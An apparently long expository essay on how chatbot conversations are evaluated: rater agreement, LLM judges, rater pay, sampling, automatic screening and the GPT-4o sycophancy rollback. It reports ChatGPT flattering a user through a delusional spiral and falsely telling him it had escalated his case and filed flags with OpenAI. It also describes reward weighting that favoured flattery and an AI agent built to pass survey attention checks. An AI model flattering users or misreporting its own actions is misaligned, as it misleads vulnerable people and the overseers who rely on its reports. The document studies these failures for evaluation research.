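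The user's first request worked well as a substitute for the missing text. Siro and colleagues found it by searching for phrases such as "looking for", and raters who saw it agreed with one another at least as well as those who read everything. GPT-4's summaries helped less, and raters complained that they left out the user's emotions. The study used only 40 conversations, so small differences in kappa could easily be due to chance. The method also depends on users keeping the same preference throughout, as film seekers usually do. A rater who saw only Marta's first message, about a forgotten birthday, would learn nothing about the wedding.

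High agreement among raters didn't guarantee good labels. The first-request group's usefulness labels matched those from the other conditions less well than the summary group's did, and Siro and colleagues suspect that raters in the first-request group sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. They had no ratings from the people who had originally been looking for films, so they could not establish which amount of context leads to the right answer.

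### Scoring the reply or the interaction so far

Raters can see the full conversation and still be asked to judge only a single reply. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, compared two ways of scoring Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Eight users pursued 30 set goals. For half of the goals, they scored each reply by itself from 1 to 5, and for the other half, they scored the interaction up to that point. Three outside raters per method then listened to the recordings and answered the same question as the users.

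Raters who scored each reply by itself ranked the replies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their average scores correlated 0.76 with the users' own. For the running score, the correlation fell to 0.26 between raters and 0.36 with users. Later that year, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, reported slightly lower values for the running score, 0.20 and 0.32. They also had three novices score each reply by itself, and the novices' scores still correlated 0.75 with one another.

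The raters who scored single replies also had the full conversation, so missing text doesn't explain this gap. They were told to use the user's reaction, such as a rephrased request, but they didn't have to keep a running score. A rater keeping a running score has to decide how much an earlier failure still counts once the system has corrected it, and whether a question about the weather belongs to the same interaction as the cancelled appointment before it. Raters marked where they thought each new interaction began, and their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.16. Even users were sometimes unsure of their own running scores, and the researchers discarded those turns.

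The narrower judgement is more repeatable because it leaves out the parts that people disagree about. A correlation of 0.94 shows that raters can tell consistently whether Alexa did what the user had just asked, but it doesn't show how the session went. If raters scored each sympathetic reply to Marta only on how well it answered her last message, they could agree almost perfectly and give every reply full marks. A running score would at least reflect the pattern across replies, but at the level of agreement found here, it would depend heavily on who did the rating.

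The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Amazon's researchers designed the winning method themselves, and the user study treated every request as self-contained in six of its eight task types, which suits rating single replies. The running score came from work on a telephone line for bus information, where callers wanted much the same thing.

Scores for single replies also help predict satisfaction with the whole conversation. Bodigutla and colleagues collected 1,042 session ratings from ten other users and trained a model to predict whether each user was satisfied. Their November 2019 paper reports that accuracy rose from 68% to 79% when the model also received estimated scores for the individual replies. These scores were averaged, which gives every reply the same weight. In a follow-up, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla,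 Tiwari and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a user can be dissatisfied even though most replies succeeded. They built a model that learns how much weight to give each reply. Its predictions correlated 0.70 with users' session ratings, compared with 0.63 for the previous type of model. The new model also differed in other ways, so the unequal weights may account for only part of the gain.

### Outside raters and the people who had the conversation

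*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* compares users' satisfaction scores with those of outside raters, both for single replies and for whole sessions. The users brought their own questions, and people with access to search engines played the assistant. Each outside rater read the whole conversation, scored each reply and then scored the session, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median of three raters matched the user's score for 39% of replies and 33% of sessions. Much of the mismatch was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". When the researchers merged those two grades, the figures rose to 68% and 62%.

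The advantage for turns is small and depends on the measure. The researchers also checked whether outside raters put two items in the same order as the user had. On the full scale, raters matched the user's order about three percentage points more often for turns than for sessions under one way of combining the three raters' ratings, and two points less often under another.

More deliberation brought the raters close to unanimity but did little to improve their estimates of users' satisfaction. Raters who disagreed about a session first reconsidered alone, then saw one another's scores, and finally met to discuss them. On the merged scale, agreement among the raters rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.99, while the share of sessions on which they matched the user rose by less than five percentage points.

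To find out why, the researchers examined 33 conversations in which the user's score and the outside verdict differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower score in 29 of them. Eight of these users complained that answers were too short to be useful, three that they were too long, and two that replies took too long. One found the tone aggressive, and another eight gave no reason. An outside rater reading a finished transcript doesn't have to wait for replies or rely on the answers. As in Siro and colleagues' experiment, the people with less information gave higher scores, although here they had read the whole conversation.

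The same data suggest that who rates a conversation matters more than how much of it they rate at once. The researchers tried to predict which of two sessions a user had rated higher. Predictions from the user's own scores for individual replies were right 86–88% of the time. Predictions from outside raters' scores for the replies were right 65–70% of the time, and those from outside raters' initial scores for whole sessions did no better, at 65%. Part of the users' advantage comes from consistency, since each user scored the replies and then the session in one sitting.

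### Whether session scores hide the replies that matter

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should score individual replies, because a few replies may decide how satisfied the user is and a score for the whole conversation dilutes their effect. An average over turns can almost hide a single disastrous reply, such as the invented drug dose.

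However, a user who scores the session directly can let that one reply outweigh everything else. A developer can't tell from a session score which reply to fix, though. Wang and colleagues assert the dilution without measuring it, and their case is weakest when no single reply is decisive, as with Marta's refusal of the wedding invitation. Their benchmark compares models by replacing one reply in a recorded conversation and scoring the replacement. This makes the comparison fair, but the conversation never continues, so the benchmark can't measure a reply's later effects.

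The paper has stronger evidence on a related point, that satisfaction depends on the user. Ninety users scored 6,474 replies on planning tasks such as trips and recipes. When LLM judges knew nothing about the user, their scores correlated with the user's own at only 0.13 to 0.21, depending on the prompt. A judge that also received a profile of the user, with a summary of their ratings and complaints from other tasks, reached 0.36. Reusing the user's scores from similar earlier replies achieved 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from knowing how strictly the user scores. The judge in these tests was Qwen3-8B, a small model. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, still a modest correlation. Some of the context a rater needs may therefore be missing even from the whole conversation.

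### LLM judges on whole conversations

An LLM judge can read every message, which seems to make excerpts unnecessary. On complete transcripts, the best LLM judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. For *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and five human experts judged the speakers in 100 conversations between voice models. Claude matched the experts' majority verdict in 89% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. This comparison slightly favors Claude, because a panel's majority verdict is more consistent than a single expert's. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* provides similar support, as its human raters agreed with one another and disagreed with the judge on fewer than 5% of 175 pairs of dialogues.

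LLM judges match human labels most often when the case is clear. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn. On a two-way scale, the LLM judge matched the people's label 93% of the time when all five agreed, but 76% of the time when the most popular label had only two votes. On a finer scale, the figures were 63% and 34%. All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items, so a test made up of clear cases would overstate how often the judge matches people.

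*ES-MemEval* (2026) comes closer to Marta's situation, since its dialogues offer long-term emotional support. Agreement between the judge and people had a kappa of 0.57 for one system and only 0.19 for another, yet the judge gave exactly the same score as people on 70% of the first system's dialogues and 87% of the second's. People had rated nearly all of the second system's dialogues highly, and when almost every score is the same, kappa can be low even if the raters rarely differ. The kappa of 0.19 is therefore poor evidence that the judge failed. But with 30 dialogues and such uniform scores, the test could hardly show whether the judge would recognise a bad one.

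Long inputs can make AI judges unreliable. In *LongRM* (2025), Tang, Ji and colleagues asked four open-weight models to choose between two answers about a text. Most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens, but by 4,000 tokens all had fallen below 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Some failed because they did not give a verdict in the required form. In *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which includes dialogue tasks, most of the open models became inconsistent only beyond 32,000 tokens, when swapping the order of the two options changed their verdicts.

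Judges that do equally well on short texts can also differ on long ones. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability without writing out any reasoning. On the main benchmarks, the best five were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from GPT-5.6 answering without reasoning. On long inputs, even the strongest trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 percentage points. A developer who chooses a judge by its results on excerpts may therefore choose the wrong one for whole conversations.

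### Contradictions and other faults spread over several turns

A judge that can process a long transcript may still miss a conflict between two distant statements that each look fine alone. In 2024, *Dialogue You Can Trust* compared GPT-4o's labels for errors in dialogue with human ones. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) reports that GPT-4o handled factual and common-sense errors well but struggled with repetition and self-contradiction. GPT-4o is long superseded, but Shil and Samui argue that LLM judges still can't reliably track what a chatbot has committed itself to.

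Shil and Samui's alternative extracts the claims in each reply and compares them with earlier ones. In their example, a chatbot says in its first reply that skipping breakfast slows the metabolism, and in its fourth that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The fourth reply answers the question and stays on the subject, so it scores 0.80 for relevance and 1 for its connection to the earlier conversation, but only 0.05 for logical coherence. The weighted average is 0.615, just above the pass mark of 0.60. The reply fails only because a separate rule caps the score at 0.40 when there is a contradiction. An LLM judge that gives one overall mark could pass a contradictory reply in the same way, even if it had detected the contradiction. Shil and Samui report that their tool finds more distant inconsistencies than LLM judges do, though the comparison promotes their tool.

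*VISTA* (2025) shows the effect of context on this task more directly. The test used 250 dialogues in which a reply contradicts an earlier one and 250 in which none does. Checking a reply claim by claim, without the full dialogue, missed many of the contradictions. With the dialogue history added, the method caught some of those it had missed and outperformed an ordinary LLM judge on four of the five models tested. The exception was the small Llama-3.1-8B, on which the ordinary judge caught 94% of contradictions, but only 52% of the dialogues it flagged contained one. Flagging every dialogue would have been correct 50% of the time, since half of them contained a contradiction.

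Even a fault that the judge detects may not affect the final score. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand, in conversations with five to nine user messages. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the automatic quality check flagged none. In an overlapping batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. It did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, and worst on those that could be detected only from the whole conversation. One user, for example, asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the assistant to confirm the order anyway.

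The scoring form and the quality check seem to explain these results better than a failure to follow long conversations does. In its written notes, the judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the confirmation of an order. The form had categories only for the user's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 ended up under tone of voice. The quality check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a breach of a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is therefore weak evidence of what an LLM judge can detect with a suitable form. The notes are also an imperfect measure of detection, because the researchers sorted them by keyword and did not report how many were false alarms.

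A judge can miscount events even when its form has the right categories. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 often agreed with human raters on how voice assistants compared, but they recorded far fewer safety events and fewer turns in which the assistant recovered from a mistake. GPT-5 tended to credit partial effort and overlook risky actions that the user had not confirmed. A developer could use such a judge for a first comparison of two versions of an assistant, but its count of safety failures would probably be too low for both.

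## Pay, attention and the cost of reading a long conversation

To check an LLM judge's count of failures, a person has to read the conversation, and some conversations are very long. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a force-field vest, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a republished New York Times story.

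Brooks told Fortune (2026) that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check and that it kept reassuring him. A rater who saw one of those reassurances in an excerpt would have needed some mathematics to mark it down, and would not have known that Brooks had asked before. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he finally broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

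Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. It is over a million words long, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks realised ChatGPT had been egging him on, he told it to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and a few hours later that it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

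More context would not have exposed the false report, because the transcript doesn't show what ChatGPT can do. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, told Nolan that the claims were convincing enough to make him wonder whether the company had added the ability.

### Adding up the flags

Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released as part of its research with MIT. Each is a prompt that asks a language model a narrow question about a message. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

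These are per-turn ratings. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the model receives a snippet of conversation, judges only the last message and answers yes, no or unsure. A single yes for agreement means little, since a chatbot often has good reason to agree. But over three weeks of talk about levitation beams and threats to the internet, the chatbot agreed in 85% of messages, and counting the ratings was enough to reveal this pattern.

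The count is useful only if somebody acts on it. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was not connected to the rest of its safety process. Landymore adds that OpenAI had not said whether it used these tools on live conversations. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun to encourage breaks during long sessions.

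The percentages also need a baseline. If ChatGPT agreed just as steadily with people planning a holiday, the 85% figure would not distinguish Brooks from other users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages to 19 users who reported psychological harm, but it had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it doesn't provide a baseline either. Adler's result is good evidence that ChatGPT flattered Brooks almost continuously, but weaker evidence that counting flattery would identify the users in danger.

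Results also depend on how the flags on individual messages are combined. For most of their figures, Phang and colleagues flagged a conversation if any one message triggered the classifier. Checking more messages makes it easier to find a rare fault, but under this rule it also makes a false alarm more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 95% of harmless 300-message conversations.

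Phang and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted score. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, it is the chance that K messages drawn at random include at least one flagged message:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K set at 10, a conversation of 100 messages scores 0.19 if two are flagged and almost exactly 1 if 85 are, so the score distinguishes occasional faults from persistent ones. But a conversation with one flagged message would score only 0.10 even if that message contained instructions for suicide, so a developer needs a separate rule for faults that are serious even once.

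### The price of a full reading

The table shows the estimated cost of reading Brooks's transcript. The estimate assumes exactly a million words, a reading speed of 240 words a minute and pay of $15 an hour, with no time for answering questions or taking breaks.

| Material | Reading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 200-word excerpt | 50 seconds | $0.21 |
| Fifty such excerpts | 42 minutes | $10 |
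| Half the transcript | 35 hours | $520 |
| The whole transcript | 69 hours | $1,040 |
| The whole transcript, five readers | 347 hours | $5,210 |

The last row is there because Müller and colleagues needed about five raters for a reasonably stable satisfaction score, even with short conversations.

A company can easily afford $1,040 for a full reading when it investigates a serious incident. For routine testing, though, the same money would pay for reading 5,000 excerpts, each from a different conversation. Even Smith and colleagues, whose conversations had only twelve messages, needed about six hours of labour to compare two models on one question.

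Reading time is also a problem for researchers once they have more than one transcript. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 1,090 hours, or 27 forty-hour weeks, to read them all once. The researchers read samples, reviewed every transcript and used a language model to label each message.

Researchers often skip human evaluation even for much shorter texts. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on computer-written summaries of at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, no human evaluated the long summaries. In twenty papers, researchers complained that human evaluation was expensive, difficult or slow.

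### Flat pay and the incentive to skim

The table is based on the assumption that people read what they are paid to read. Crowdworkers usually receive a fixed sum per task, so their hourly wage depends on their speed. If a conversation takes four minutes to read and the task pays $1, a careful rater earns $15 an hour, while one who skims it in a minute earns $60. Skimming is more tempting with long conversations because it saves more time, and a plausible score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the rater skimmed.

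*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) reports a test in which workers earned $1.50 for a task on news summaries and $2 for one on stories, which were longer. At $15 an hour, $2 pays for eight minutes. Although the longer task paid more, the fastest worker on each task still earned the most per hour.

The hourly rate that researchers report is often their own estimate. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021), workers received 22 cents for judging five statements, which the researchers estimated was roughly $9 an hour. That implies about 88 seconds for reading the instructions and giving all five answers. The same paper cites studies from 2016 and 2018 of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Those workers averaged $2–5 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The figures are old, but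 at such wages, working fast is one of the few ways to earn more.

Krishna and colleagues avoided the problem by hiring freelancers with relevant professional experience and paying them $15–20 for each hour they worked. Some took half an hour to an hour longer than estimated and were paid for the extra time. Hourly pay removes the reward for skimming, but it gives a dishonest worker a reason to work slowly, and the researcher has to pay more if the job takes longer than planned.

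### Whether higher pay buys better judgement

Raising a flat fee doesn't change which strategy earns workers the most. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) had Mechanical Turk workers put traffic-camera images in chronological order at different rates of pay. Better-paid workers completed more sets but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, in which workers who received more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the payment method mattered more than the amount. Workers paid for completing a puzzle did better work, for less money, than those paid for each word they found.

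In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that performance bonuses helped on tasks where extra effort produced better work, but not on other tasks. Bonuses should therefore help when raters look for contradictions in a long transcript, because a rater who reads more will find more.

Researchers can pay raters a bonus for quality only when they know the right answer. For example, they can plant a contradiction in a conversation and pay the raters who find it. But they have no right answer for whether forty turns of sympathy were good for a user. If they instead gave the bonus to raters who agreed with the majority, raters would do best by guessing the conventional score. Bonuses are therefore most useful for finding the faults that are easiest to define.

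### Attention checks, fatigue and AI-written answers

The usual defence against skimming is an attention check, a question that anyone who has read the material can answer. *Locally Typical Sampling* put one in every task and discarded the responses that failed it. According to *COMPASS* (2022), a 2019 study by Ippolito and colleagues hid one check among eleven questions about story passages, and workers did little better on it than they would have by guessing.

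Passing a check shows only that the rater read the part it covers. A rater who reads a random quarter of a conversation, and guesses among four options when the answer is elsewhere, passes one check 44% of the time and all three of three checks 8% of the time. Three checks would be adequate for Marta's forty turns, but in a million-word conversation they would leave stretches as long as several novels unchecked. Checks also tend to cover facts, and a rater can remember the name of Marta's sister without noticing that the chatbot never took the sister's side.

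Tiredness may not be the reason for poor ratings. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata et al., 2017) examined nine million labels by Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom had repeated the same task for weeks or months. The quality of each worker's labels hardly changed and could be predicted from their first five tasks. This suggests that choosing good raters matters more than resting them. However, the tasks were short and separate, so the results are weak evidence of how well someone would rate in the fiftieth hour of reading a single transcript.

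Raters can get faster with practice as they work through a long text. When Krishna and colleagues had people check clauses of a summary against the story it came from, the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses and 41 seconds over all of them. Once readers knew the story, they judged further clauses quickly. Dividing a long conversation among many raters prevents fatigue, but each rater then has to read it from the beginning or judge a part without knowing what came before.

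A more recent worry is that raters may hand the job to an AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. The sample was small, and raters may have less reason to use a model, since clicking a score takes less effort than writing a summary. But long conversations make the shortcut more tempting, and researchers often ask raters to explain their scores as a way to keep them honest, which turns rating into a writing task.

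Attention checks no longer offer much protection against workers who use language models to answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The result shows that a dishonest worker could do this, but not how many do. If some "human" ratings do come from language models, agreement between an LLM judge and those ratings partly measures how well one model agrees with another.

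### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to cut the cost is to have raters read less. Krishna and colleagues split 120 summaries into clauses, had three people judge whether the source supported each clause, and averaged each person's answers into a score. On a 100-point scale, the three scores for a summary had an average standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 14.0 when people scored whole summaries. The researchers then simulated having each person judge only a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of the summaries correlated at 0.78–0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses, where 1 means identical rankings, but variation between raters rose by 30–40%.

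A tiny sample would be enough to measure a fault as common as ChatGPT's flattery of Brooks. Suppose the transcript divides into 5,000 segments of 200 words, each with one ChatGPT message, and 85% of them show unwavering agreement. A reader of 50 random segments would find it in about 42 of them, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Reading the sample would cost $10, compared with $1,040 for the whole transcript. Excerpts work best for common faults like this one, provided that someone has already picked out Brooks's conversation from those of hundreds of millions of other users.

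The same sample would probably miss the false reports to OpenAI. If five of the 5,000 segments contain one, a random sample of fifty segments has a 5% chance of including at least one of them, while a random half of the transcript has a 97% chance. Contradictions are harder to catch because the reader needs to see both conflicting statements. A sample of half the segments includes both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time, and a sample of fifty includes both about once in 10,000 tries. Krishna and colleagues similarly caution that partial reading may fail on summaries with very few errors. It worked in their test partly because the summaries contained many errors.

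Sampling also saves less reading than it seems to. The summaries averaged just over 200 words, but the sources ran to between 3,000 and 5,200 words, and nearly all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source first. Judging only half the clauses therefore still required most of the reading. In a chat, the earlier conversation serves as the source, so a rater who judges fifty scattered replies may still need to read much of the text between them.

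### Summaries, experts and automatic screening

A 1,000-word summary of the Brooks transcript would take four minutes and cost about a dollar to read. It would cover the main events and their order well. But tone is among the first things lost in a summary. Every sentence could accurately describe a man and a chatbot developing a mathematical theory and discussing its uses, and the summary could still leave out the flattery. Siro and colleagues' raters had the same complaint about summaries of much shorter conversations.

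Pointing readers to the relevant passages instead of summarising them does not clearly help either. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in summaries and highlighted the parts of the source relevant to each clause. Readers saw 50 altered and 50 unaltered summaries and judged whether the clause in question matched the source. They were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when researchers had chosen the passages by hand. The highlights sped up only the first few judgements.

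Expert readers notice more than crowdworkers do. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites research in which crowdworkers judged the form of a text more than its content. In one study it covers, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer had people rate short stories. English teachers rated human-written stories higher than stories by GPT-2, an early language model. Crowdworkers who had passed strict entry requirements did not tell them apart, though their ratings improved when they saw a human-written and a machine-written text side by side. If crowdworkers miss the content of a few paragraphs, they are unlikely to follow a slow change over hundreds of pages.

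At an assumed $100 an hour, paying one expert to read Brooks's transcript would cost about $6,900, and that expert might be qualified to judge only part of it. A psychiatrist might recognise the signs of a delusion but be unable to tell whether the formula was nonsense, while a mathematician might dismiss the formula on the first day without noticing what was happening to Brooks. Neither would know whether ChatGPT could really alert OpenAI.

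Automatic screening is the only one of these remedies that covers everything at a tolerable price. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than three million conversations. People would have needed 100,000 hours to do this at ten seconds per classification. Automatic screening also meant that nobody at OpenAI had to read users' private conversations, but the researchers could not examine puzzling cases themselves.

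Phang and colleagues first asked broad questions about each conversation, such as whether it suggested loneliness or dependence. To save computing, they ran the related narrower classifiers only when the answer was yes. A conversation that looks like enthusiastic mathematics could be screened out at the first step. The researchers say their classifiers misclassify some messages and are better for describing patterns than for judging individual conversations.

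Moore and colleagues show how human reading can make screening more trustworthy. Their model labelled each message using the three before it as context, and its labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. For the most serious subjects, two researchers then read all 214 flagged messages, only about one in 1,800 of the total. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. Without that check, the count of violent messages would have been over 60% too high.

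Checking the flagged messages doesn't find the ones the model missed. Moore and colleagues note that people may use euphemisms for suicide, and they set a high threshold for some of the most sensitive labels, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. A window of four messages is also too short to show a slow pattern like the one in Marta's session.

Screening can cover a longer stretch of conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a language model that reads the dialogue so far, judges it five times and raises an alarm depending on how many of the judgements agree. The model sometimes detected signs of a one-sided emotional bond as early as the user's first message. Repeating the judgement evens out chance errors, but it doesn't help with signs the model consistently misses. The test also used just 30 dialogues, all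 written by Claude, in which the signs are probably plainer than in real conversations.

### Paying the people who chat

Longitudinal studies require less reading because they measure the users, but researchers often pay those users too, and the users know that someone is watching. Phang and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of randomised trials, which may not reflect how people naturally use a chatbot. Their own trial followed 981 people for 28 days and produced 31,857 conversations, or slightly more than one per person per day. The researchers had asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and average use was only slightly higher, so many people seem to have done just the required minimum.

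Payment of this kind can bias the results in either direction. It brings in people who would never otherwise have confided in a chatbot and may be little affected by one, which could hide an effect on those who would. It may also keep people talking who would otherwise have lost interest after a week. If Marta's payment depended on a daily session, a researcher could not treat the fact that she came back every evening as a sign of attachment. And participants who know they will be paid the same for the weekly questionnaire however long they spend on it have the same reason to rush as a rater with a four-minute conversation.

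Pay alone can't explain a difference between randomly assigned groups, since everyone receives the same payment and knows about the monitoring. It can still change the size of the difference, because five minutes of paid use a day gives a chatbot far less opportunity to affect someone than Brooks's fourteen hours did. No responsible trial would ask for fourteen hours, so evidence about such heavy use has to come mainly from the logs of people who chose it.

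## Approval in the moment: the GPT-4o update and ratings of Claude conversations

Developers also get nearly free ratings from users, who can give any ChatGPT or Claude reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These users are unpaid, choose their own topics, and know what they wanted from the conversation, which avoids several of the problems with hired raters. Developers also run A/B tests, in which they give one random group of users a new version, keep another group on the old one, and compare how the two groups rate and use the chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on such measurements when it decided to release a new version of ChatGPT, which it began withdrawing four days later.

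### The update and its release checks

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a milder example in which a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

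OpenAI traces the change to the reward signals that score the model's replies during reinforcement learning. These signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the result depends on their weights. For example, a frank reply might score 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.82 to 0.67. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70.

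The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

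The new version went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What OpenAI did | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ran the model on fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Had experienced staff talk to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
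| Safety evaluations | Tested mainly for help to malicious users, and for answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B tests | Compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its internal testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

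### Short-term feedback or a missing test

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This makes the incident sound like a reason to observe users for longer.

OpenAI added in its fuller account of 2 May that no release test measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

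The missing test seems to have been the larger failure. The fault was visible in single replies, and users began complaining right away. A rater asked whether the answer about the cereal cafe flattered the user could have caught it from that answer alone. A longer A/B test with the same measurements might have strengthened the case for release, since people who enjoy flattery may keep coming back for it. Daily return, which covers a longer period than a thumbs rating, was also higher for the flattering version.

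More time might have shown whether users grew tired of the praise. The public complaints don't show this, because they came from the most vocal users, who are not a random sample. OpenAI has not published figures showing that the average user's approval fell.

The averages in an A/B test can also hide serious effects on a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test group of 100,000. If all 70 gave up ChatGPT, the share of users who return would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. If they came back more often because the chatbot confirmed their delusions, the new version would look slightly better.

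An A/B test also compares a new version only with the current one, so it can miss a fault they share. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT came in May, after the rollback.

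OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let some volunteers try new versions before release, and to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results are good. It still had commercial reasons to count return visits. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended paying attention to return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is reasonable for somebody who uses it to write code, but people who have become dependent on ChatGPT also come back, so return visits can't be used to tell usefulness from dependence.

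### A week of use as the measure of success

OpenAI has not said how long its A/B test ran. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests at Meta, where the team developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The tests typically compared 10% of traffic on the new version with another 10% on the old one.

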